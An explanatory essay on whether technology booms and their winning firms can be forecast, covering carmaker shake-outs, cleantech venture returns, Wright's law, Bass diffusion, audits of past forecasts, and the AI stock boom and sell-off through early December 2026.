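A dated forecast can come true only if investors with enough money to move the price ignore it. This limits any public method, including the LPPLS formula. Sealed forecasts, like those of Sornette's group, avoid the problem until someone opens them. Forecasts that give a probability instead of a date don't have this limit, because a rational bubble can persist even when all investors agree on its monthly chance of bursting.

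## Can the surviving technologies and firms be picked in advance?

An investor who can't time a crash could try to buy only what will survive it. That requires predicting whether the technology will spread, whether the companies making it will earn profits, and whether people who buy their shares during the boom will gain. Railways and optical fibre spread, but many of the people who financed them lost money. The three outcomes have diverged just as much in other industries.

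### Cars, Amazon and Cisco

American car production grew from about 124,000 in 1909 to about 4.5 million in 1929, but most carmakers disappeared. The economist Steven Klepper counted 274 carmakers in 1909, the peak, and nine in 1941. A carmaker picked at random from the 274 had at best a one in 30 chance of still making cars in 1941. Shareholders' odds were a little better, because some carmakers sold themselves to stronger ones, as Cadillac did to General Motors in 1909.

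Economists call this a shake-out. Klepper argues that it happens because a large carmaker can spread the cost of a better production method over more cars. The largest companies therefore improve fastest and cut their prices, and small ones can't match them. Ford sold the Model T for $850 in 1908 and for less than $300 by the mid-1920s. Such price cuts brought cars to ordinary households and drove many carmakers out of business.

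Amazon survived its industry's shake-out, but its shares didn't pass their 1999 high until October 2009. They fell 94 percent, from a close of about $107 in December 1999 to about $6 in September 2001, while annual sales nearly doubled to $3.1 billion. By the end of 2021 they were worth about 31 times their 1999 high. Amazon was also lucky in its timing. It borrowed €690 million from bond investors in February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, while the online toy shop eToys ran out of money a year later.

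Spreading money across the whole industry would not have solved the problem. Suppose an investor in December 1999 knew that one of 20 online shops would dominate, but not which one, and put $1,000 into each. If the other 19 became worthless, the $20,000 portfolio was worth $1,000 in October 2009 and did not recover its original value until early 2020. Pástor and Veronesi are right that a few giants can justify a high average price, but investors may have to wait decades for the returns.

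Investors who bought shares in the networking equipment maker Cisco at their March 2000 peak picked a survivor but paid too much for it. Cisco's yearly profit grew from $2.7 billion in 2000 to about $10 billion in 2025, but its shares did not pass that peak until December 2025.

### The clean-energy venture boom

Venture capitalists tried to pick winners in clean energy just as the technology was about to spread. John Doerr, a partner at Kleiner Perkins, said in 2007 that green technology was "bigger than the Internet". According to Clean Energy Trust, first-round investment rose from $123 million in 16 companies in 2006 to nearly $1 billion in more than 100 companies in 2008, then fell to very little. Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues calculate in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2017) that venture firms put more than $25 billion into the sector from 2006 to 2011 and got back less than half.

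The results depended heavily on what a company made. An earlier working paper, Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, estimates what first-round investors got back:

| Type of company | Returned per dollar invested |
|---|---|
| Software, including smart thermostats | About $3.50 |
| Finance for solar farms and similar projects | $0.25 |
| Other services, such as recycling and energy audits | $0.20 |
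| New materials, chemicals and processes | $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |

Companies developing new materials needed hundreds of millions of dollars for factories before anyone knew whether the product would sell. They then had to compete on price with ordinary panels and fuels, and few large energy companies wanted to acquire them. Software companies could test an idea much more cheaply.

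These figures are rough, because Gaddy and colleagues had to assume that first-round investors owned 12 percent of each company when they sold, and they counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without raising money or finding a buyer. Single companies also affect the results a lot. The companies funded in 2010 returned 45 percent a year, but counting the thermostat maker Nest as a software company turns that into a loss of 23 percent a year. Tesla isn't in the sample because its first round was in 2004. That round gained its investors about $185 million by the day Tesla went public, more than a third of what the hardware group lost.

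Doerr was right about demand. The world's solar capacity grew from about 70 gigawatts at the end of 2011 to about 1,900 at the end of 2024. But Solyndra, Nanosolar and MiaSolé had bet that a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium would replace silicon, and Chinese factories made silicon panels so cheaply that the start-ups couldn't compete. Falling prices spread solar power but ruined many panel makers, just as the Model T's falling price spread the car but ruined many carmakers.

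Choosing among listed solar companies wasn't much easier. Q-Cells, Suntech and SunPower went public in 2005, and First Solar followed in 2006. The first three, or their main businesses, later went bankrupt. First Solar, which used a different kind of thin film, survived, but its shares lost more than 90 percent of their value between 2008 and 2012.

### Wright's law

The spread of solar power was easier to foresee than the fate of solar companies, because panels had been getting cheaper for decades. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a pattern in the cost of making aeroplanes that also fits many other products. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

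cost = starting cost × (total output / starting output)^(−b)

If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, roughly the figure for solar panels, b is 0.32. A product that costs $100 when the factory has made 1,000 units then gets cheaper like this:

| Total units made | Cost of the next unit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 |
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 4,000 | $64 |
| 8,000 | $51 |
| 16,000 | $41 |

The first $20 reduction in cost requires making 1,000 more units, while the last $10 requires 8,000 more. To use the law to predict when cost will reach a given level, a forecaster also has to predict output. Cost falls about 7 percent a year if total output doubles every three years, but less than 4 percent a year if it doubles every six.

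A simpler method, a general form of Moore's law, ignores output and assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. It makes the same forecast as Wright's law while output grows steadily. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods on past data and found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When one method was badly wrong, the other usually was too.

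The similarity makes it hard to tell whether making more of something lowers its cost or a lower cost leads people to buy more. Forecasters can often ignore this question, but it matters to a government that plans to subsidise production, because the subsidy will bring down costs only if higher output lowers them.

### Testing the forecasts on the past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the simpler method on historical cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Going through the records year by year, they calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and projected it up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

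They also wanted to know how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error is proportional to

T + T²/m

where T is the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from random shocks, which add up over time, and the second from having misjudged the trend, which matters more the further it is projected. With five past changes, the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one year. Using 16 changes cuts the 20-year error by about a third. The actual errors were larger than this version predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, but they grew with time much as the formula implies.

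Solar panels show how wide a price forecast can be when it accounts for uncertainty. Their price fell about 10 percent a year from 1980 to 2013, when it reached 82 cents per watt of capacity. For 2024, Farmer and Lafond's full formula gives a central forecast of 27 cents in 2013 money, with a 95 percent chance of a price between about 6 cents and $1.28. By late 2024 panels sold for about 10 cents on the world market, or between 7 and 8 cents in 2013 money. The price fell, as the central forecast predicted, and was within the range, but the range also included prices well above the 2013 level.

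Farmer and Lafond excluded from the test 13 of their original 66 technologies, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One was nuclear power, whose cost in the United States rose two- or threefold while experts kept forecasting about a third of the true figure. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. The results therefore show that steady improvement tends to continue, but not that anyone can tell early on which technologies will improve.

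In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues forecast the cost of the world's energy using methods back-tested on more than 50 technologies. They point out that most earlier energy models had overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how fast they would spread. They forecast that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping the fossil-fuel system. Farmer worked on both papers, so these back-tests aren't fully independent evidence.

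Such tests are also rare. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods that extend past trends, examined the full text of 327 articles. Only 25 described their methods and data clearly and also checked their forecasts against data they had held back.

### Forecasting how many people will buy

A falling cost doesn't show how many people will want a product. The usual tool for that is a model that the marketing professor Frank Bass published in 1969. Some people buy a new product on their own initiative, and others buy because people around them already have it:

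new buyers this year = (p + q × share who have bought) × people who haven't bought yet

Here p measures independent buying and q measures imitation. Sales start slowly, speed up as people imitate earlier buyers, and fall once most of the likely customers own the product. The model fits the sales history of many household appliances well.

Its weakness is that early sales contain little information about the size of the market. Take one product with 100 million possible buyers, a p of 1 percent and a q of 40 percent, and another with 200 million possible buyers, a p of 0.5 percent and a q of 38 percent:

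| Year | Sales in the smaller market (millions) | Sales in the larger market (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| 11 | 10.5 (peak) | 15.4 |
| 14 | 7.3 | 19.4 (peak) |

For six years, sales in the two markets never differ by more than 2 percent, far less than the ordinary noise in sales figures, yet one market peaks at nearly twice the size of the other. Investors have to decide during those years how many factories to pay for. In 1990, Bass, Vijay Mahajan and Eitan Muller accepted that by the time there is enough data to estimate the model reliably, it is too late to use it for forecasting. The model also assumes that the product will catch on, and whether it will is often what investors most want to know.

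### How past technology forecasts turned out

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked old forecasts that a certain technology would arrive by a certain year. It counted a forecast as correct if the error was no more than 30 percent of the time ahead, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the hit rates as 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones.

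Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate about dates, while experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point. Events happened earlier than predicted about as often as later, which is surprising if hype makes forecasters too hopeful.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same 30 percent rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. Forecasts based on trends again beat expert opinion. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten, partly because the rule allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a 30-year one.

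Kott and Perconti's own audit was much more favorable. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020, most of them from the 1990s, and asked ten senior army scientists to score them from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. But a forecast counted as entirely true if a tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, so it lost no points if the technology arrived ten years early. The audit also left out important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

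The audits agree most about which fields are predictable. In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half arrived by 2000, but about 80 percent of those in computers and communication did. Kott and Perconti quote Albright's explanation that computing power was already rising and its cost already falling in 1967. This fits the evidence from cost records.

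Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that anyone can learn much from such audits. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and few give a probability. Hardly any audit compares the forecasters with a simple alternative, such as extending the latest trend, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. He also found it hard to learn from the results of Mullins's study, which his employer had commissioned. The hit rates are therefore best read as rough guides, although more than one audit supports the view that trends predict better than opinion.

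### Breakthroughs and winning companies

The cost and spread of a technology that is already improving steadily are the easiest things to forecast, at least within a wide range. Breakthroughs are much harder, and even a smooth long-run trend can consist of jumps whose timing nobody knows how to predict. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million records of electronic components, a field known for regular progress. Across 29 measures of performance, such as the speed of memory chips, 78 percent of the bursts of large improvement lasted a single year. They also tried to forecast the next advance in 204 such measures, and adding data on competition between manufacturers and on the range of products for sale did not improve the forecasts.

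Forecasters also miss some technologies entirely, as Gartner did when it left generative AI off its 2022 chart. And predicting a technology's cost doesn't show who will keep the profit. In 2006, an investor could have used Wright's law to predict that solar panels would get much cheaper, but not that customers would receive most of the benefit.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters can improve their odds of picking a surviving company. Klepper found that carmakers lasted longer if they had entered early or if their founders had worked for a leading carmaker. With Kenneth Simons, he found that experienced radio manufacturers came to dominate American television production. But researchers found these patterns after the shake-outs were over, and none of the audits scored predictions about which company would win. Venture capitalists, who choose companies for a living, typically spread a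 fund over ten to twenty start-ups and expect most to fail.

Investors with a good rule for choosing companies still need to buy at a sensible price. Someone who bought RCA at its 1929 peak, expecting radio's leader to succeed in television, would have been right about the company but still waited decades to break even.

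## The AI boom from 2022 to December 2026 as a test

The AI boom is the first technology boom since the dot-com years that is big enough to move the whole stock market, and many people published forecasts of how it would turn out. By early December 2026 the test was only half finished. Technology shares had fallen sharply from an October record, but investors who sold at the earliest official warning would still have done better to hold on.

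### From ChatGPT to the October record

The Nasdaq composite closed at 11,468 on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. It ended 2023 at 15,011, 2024 at 19,311 and 2025 at 23,242. The index reached a record close of 27,600 on 6 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), 141 percent above its close on the day of ChatGPT's release. Nvidia was then worth almost $6 trillion. Its shares had already risen 20-fold since 2022 by that August, when Andersson and colleagues, five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote about the boom.

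The rise had two serious interruptions. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled American ones and investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips. That April, President Trump's tariffs sent the Nasdaq down to 15,268, which was 24 percent below its record from the previous December. The index set a new record less than three months later.

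Investment grew even faster than share prices. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023 and about $400 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI.

### From cash to debt

At first these four companies paid for nearly all of this out of profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. Many people thought this made the boom safer than earlier ones. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in October 2025 that a dot-com-style bust was possible but less likely to damage the whole financial system, because companies were not financing the boom with debt.

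By late 2025, some large technology companies were turning to debt to pay for AI. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September. Meta sold $30 billion the next month and arranged about $27 billion more through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, which kept that debt off Meta's own accounts. 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that AI spending had turned cash flow negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon by the third quarter of 2026. If a company's business brings in $40 billion in a quarter and it spends $45 billion on building, it must get the other $5 billion from savings, lenders or new shareholders.

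Negative cash flow doesn't make these giants Ponzi borrowers in Minsky's sense, because they could stop building and pay their debts from their other businesses. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them, has no other business. According to a headline on 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026), CoreWeave's bondholders were selling by mid-October, just after the boom's peak.

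Nvidia had also committed billions of dollars to other companies through investments and financial guarantees. If one of those companies is also a customer and gets into trouble, Nvidia could lose the sales, the investment and the guaranteed money at once.

### Two months of falling prices

Chip shares fell first. The PHLX Semiconductor index closed lower on each of the eight trading days after 6 October and lost 15.7 percent, EconoTimes reports, while the S&P 500 barely moved. The slide came within days of good news about demand from the chip manufacturer TSMC, which reported revenue growth of 41 percent.

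The rest of the technology sector followed on 5 November. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, its biggest daily drop in 19 months, and AMD and Micron each lost more than 17 percent, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). The Nasdaq fell another 5.3 percent on 20 November to 22,618, its lowest close of the autumn. Ten of the 11 sectors of the S&P 500 also lost ground that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026).

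The S&P 500 rebounded 5.6 percent the following week, its best week since April 2025, although on the Wednesday it fell as much as 3.2 percent before recovering most of that loss. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) describes investors as divided between hunting for bargains and worrying about AI costs, borrowing and returns. Chip shares fell more than 10 percent in November for the second month in a row, which had not happened since 2008, and ended the month about a quarter below their level at the end of September (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). On 4 December the Nasdaq dropped 2.4 percent to close at 24,187 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

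The more an index depends on AI, the more it has lost:

| Index | 6 October | 4 December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 51,521 | 50,761 | −1.5% |
| S&P 500 | 7,819 | 7,297 | −6.7% |
| Nasdaq composite | 27,600 | 24,187 | −12.4% |
| PHLX Semiconductor | 13,218 | About 9,400 | −29% |

The indexes' losses rank in the same order as in 2000–02, when the Dow lost much less than the Nasdaq. Late in the session on 4 December, the S&P 500 was down 1.5 percent even though more of its stocks had risen than fallen, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

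### Nvidia's troubles and everyone else's

Nvidia's share price swung sharply in the autumn for reasons that had little to do with demand for AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned suddenly in mid-November. On 20 November the shares fell 14 percent after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounting, leaving them more than 40 percent below their October peak. They jumped 31 percent in a day when the company reinstated Huang. On 3 December senators questioned him about advanced chips that had ended up in China, and the next day the shares lost 7.8 percent on a report that Nvidia would miss its deadline for filing quarterly accounts.

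These troubles probably made the fall worse, but they did not start it. Chip shares had been sliding for a month before Huang resigned, and on 5 November AMD and Micron lost nearly twice as much as Nvidia. According to Bloomberg figures in 凤凰网, Nvidia accounted for about 23 percent of the Nasdaq 100's decline up to 25 November. Even if its scandals caused all of Nvidia's loss, more than three-quarters of the decline came from other companies. The market had its best day since April 2025 when Huang returned, which suggests that Nvidia's problems deepened the November low.

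OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12), roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter. Customers may be spending less on AI than expected, or they may be moving to OpenAI's rivals. Even a move to rivals would affect more than OpenAI, because other companies have built their plans around it. Oracle, for example, agreed in 2025 to supply it with about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years. On 4 December Oracle's shares hit their lowest level in more than three years, and CoreWeave's fell about 12 percent. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15 percent to a loss of 7 percent within the day.

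Politics was a separate cause. Several candidates who opposed new data centres won seats in the midterm elections in early November, and new limits on building them would hurt chip makers no matter how useful AI is.

Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for the fall in AI shares than they seem. The Federal Reserve was expecting to raise rates again in December, and higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits. But the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell as the shares fell, from at least 5.28 percent on the day of the Nasdaq's record to 5.02 percent on 4 December. Investors must therefore have changed their minds about AI profits or about the risk of waiting for them.

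### Anthropic on the stock market

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first leading AI laboratory to go public, and its offering was the largest ever. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to a fifth of the shares for small investors. By Goldfarb and Kirsch's reasoning, this kind of access lets novices into a boom.

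The price has gone both ways:

| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 |
| 19 November, highest price of the first day | $115 |
| 19 November, close | Just over $97 |
| Week of 23 November, lowest price | $73.85 |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |

KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) reports the first-day high and the 27 November close. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), which draws partly on CNBC, reports the low and the last close. Someone who bought at the start of trading, at about $111, was down by a third within a week and had nearly recovered a few days later.

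The 44 percent rise from the low to the 30 November close doesn't show that buyers were irrational, though it may be true that nobody knows what the company is worth. In the earlier example of a young company that reinvests its earnings for ten years, raising the expected growth rate from 25 to 30 percent raises the value by 47 percent. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 and that it still lost $42 billion. Given that record, sensible investors could disagree about the growth rate by far more than five percentage points.

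The recovery also suggests that investors have not given up on AI altogether. Anthropic's shares reached their highest closing price four days before news of OpenAI's shortfall sent other AI shares down.

### What the warnings were worth

The ECB raised the possibility of an AI-related bubble early, in its *Financial Stability Review* of 20 November 2024, because a few companies made up so much of the market's value. On 8 October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that the risk of a sharp correction had increased and that share prices of AI-focused technology companies looked especially stretched. The IMF published a similar warning on 14 October, and the ECB returned to the subject on 26 November.

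Others thought the comparison with the dot-com boom was wrong. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said on 29 October 2025 that this boom was different because the highly valued companies had earnings. On the day of the Nasdaq's record in 2026, Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the Swiss bank UBS wrote of "strong conviction in the AI growth story", though she advised clients to spread their money more widely.

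| Date | Who | View | Nasdaq that day | From then to the record | From then to 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | ECB | Possible bubble | 18,966 | +46% | +28% |
| 8 October 2025 | Bank of England | Growing risk of a correction | 23,043 | +20% | +5% |
| 14 October 2025 | IMF | Prices too high | 22,522 | +23% | +7% |
| 29 October 2025 | Powell | Unlike the dot-com boom | 23,958 | +15% | +1% |
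| 26 November 2025 | ECB | Stretched prices | 23,215 | +19% | +4% |
| 6 October 2026 | UBS | AI growth will continue | 27,600 | None | −12% |

Someone who sold the Nasdaq on the ECB's first warning has missed a gain of 28 percent. The index would have to fall 22 percent from its 4 December level for that sale to break even, leaving aside interest and dividends. They could have bought back almost 20 percent cheaper in April 2025, but prices were down then because of tariffs, which the ECB had not predicted in its argument about AI.

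The warnings of autumn 2025 look much better now than they did in early October 2026. Someone who sold shares on the day of the Bank of England's statement would have earned roughly 4 or 5 percent in cash since then, which leaves them about level with someone who held on. On 20 November 2026 the seller was slightly ahead. Powell's remark has held up about as well as the warnings. Shareholders who found it reassuring have made almost nothing, and prices have swung sharply in the meantime.

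The best-timed warning came from Andersson and colleagues on 17 August 2026, seven weeks before the peak. They argued that a correction was likely whether or not prices were rational. The Nasdaq closed at a record 27,122 on 21 September (The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026)), so it was lower on the day of their warning, and selling then would have avoided a loss of 11 percent at most. They deserve no special credit for the timing, since they wrote that nobody could know when a correction would come. Their forecast was sensible, but they also said that prices could go much higher, even after a correction, so it is hard to see what could have proved them wrong.

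None of these forecasters gave all four of an index, a threshold, a date and a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for any of them. Option prices do imply a forecast, but it came late. The Cboe Volatility Index, which measures how much option traders expect the S&P 500 to swing, reached its highest level in a year on 20 November, more than six weeks after the peak.

The easiest forecast to check is still the one Ned Davis Research made in December 2025, based on the study of industry run-ups. It implied roughly even odds that chip shares would fall 40 percent from a high within two years. One year remains, and chip shares have already had a fall close to that size.

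### The technology kept growing

A fall in share prices is no evidence that AI has stalled, since the internet kept spreading while the Nasdaq collapsed after 2000. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, and models have improved a great deal since.

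Revenue has grown quickly too. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and more than doubled in 2026, even though it was flat in the last two months. On the day of the Nasdaq's record, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still said that global demand for computing power exceeded what the industry could supply.

Shareholders want to know whether revenue will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. If the $400 billion the four big companies spent in 2025 all went on equipment that lasts six years, that equipment would have to bring in about $92 billion a year, after paying for electricity and staff, to earn a 10 percent return. OpenAI's entire revenue, before costs, is $50 billion a year. Spending in 2026 will need additional income.

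The comparison is a little unfair, because buildings last longer than six years and some of the equipment serves advertising and ordinary cloud customers. But it shows that AI revenue could double every year for a while and still disappoint the people who paid for the buildings and equipment.

### How the five explanations have done

Gartner's curve has not predicted share prices. The firm placed generative AI past its peak in mid-2024, but the Nasdaq kept rising for more than two years. Gartner was more accurate about companies' disappointment with their returns on AI, which has since become investors' main worry.

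The view that stresses credit and extrapolation fits the events best so far. A useful invention set off the boom, companies first spent their own money and then borrowed, and prices began to swing violently once confidence weakened. The October slide in chip shares came right after TSMC's excellent results and looks very much like the turn in the extrapolation model, which can happen without bad news. But there has been no panic. No large lender has failed, and buyers came back in strength in the last week of November. The theory also gave no reason to expect the turn in October 2026 rather than a year earlier.

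The autumn's evidence for the rational view is mixed. Andersson and colleagues rely on Pástor and Veronesi's second model, in which a technology's success can lower share prices. Chip makers' strong sales and falling share prices fit that model. However, in the same model slightly bad news can raise the pioneers' share prices, but the news about OpenAI lowered them. The first model, in which disappointing profits lower share prices, explains this more easily. One company's sales are weak evidence about a whole technology, so neither model faces a serious challenge yet.

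Perez expected overbuilding and a collapse before any golden age, and so far there is overbuilding, or at least fear of it. Her forecast and Janeway's mostly concern what the boom will leave behind, which nobody can judge while companies are still building. But the turn to debt weakens the case that this is the safer kind of productive bubble Janeway describes.

The statistical tests found the clearest evidence of explosive prices in Micron, which was among the hardest hit on 5 November. But the same test dated the end of Nvidia's bubble to 2024, long before Nvidia's shares peaked and then fell by over 40 percent. The tests therefore identified roughly the right industry but got the timing wrong.

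### Correction or burst bubble?

Traders call a fall of 10 percent from a peak a correction and a fall of 20 percent a bear market. The Nasdaq composite has had a correction but not a bear market, since its lowest close was 18 percent below its record. *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025* (Lange, 2026) describes the Nasdaq 100 falling 20 percent below its own record during trading on 20 November. The index fell that far again on 25 November, but it recovered before the close both times.

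Chip shares have fallen well over 20 percent, but whether they have crashed, defined as a 40 percent fall, depends on the starting point. On 4 December they were 29 percent below their 6 October close and about 37 percent below their June record. They were probably even lower on 20 November, when Nvidia lost 14 percent and AMD, Micron and Broadcom each lost more than 10 percent, so the fall from the June record may have reached 40 percent that day.

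Neither the fall nor the rebound helps much in predicting what comes next. In 2025 the Nasdaq recovered from a larger fall within months, but in 2000 it rallied over the summer and then fell much further.

Lenders will probably influence the outcome more than people who watch price charts. If they keep financing data centres at bearable rates, companies can wait for revenue to catch up. If they stop, CoreWeave and similar companies would have to cut their orders, chip makers' profits would fall, and pessimists would have the bad news they lacked in October. The companies' spending plans for 2027 should show which of these is happening, as should the combined revenue of the AI laboratories, which is a better guide than OpenAI's alone.

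Forced selling could turn a moderate fall in share prices into a large one. Andersson and colleagues estimate that households in the euro area hold about €440 billion of American technology shares, mostly through funds and often without realising how concentrated those funds are. If enough households withdraw their money, the funds have to sell shares, which lowers prices and prompts more withdrawals.

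Central banks also have less room to help than they did in 2001, when the Federal Reserve cut rates quickly. In early December 2026, traders put the chance of another rate increase that month at about 95 percent, even though American employers had just cut jobs.

If the Nasdaq falls 40 percent from its record, it will stand at about 16,560. People who bought in the summer of 2026 would have lost a great deal, but someone who bought on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT would be up 44 percent. Economists could still disagree about whether the prices in between had been a bubble.
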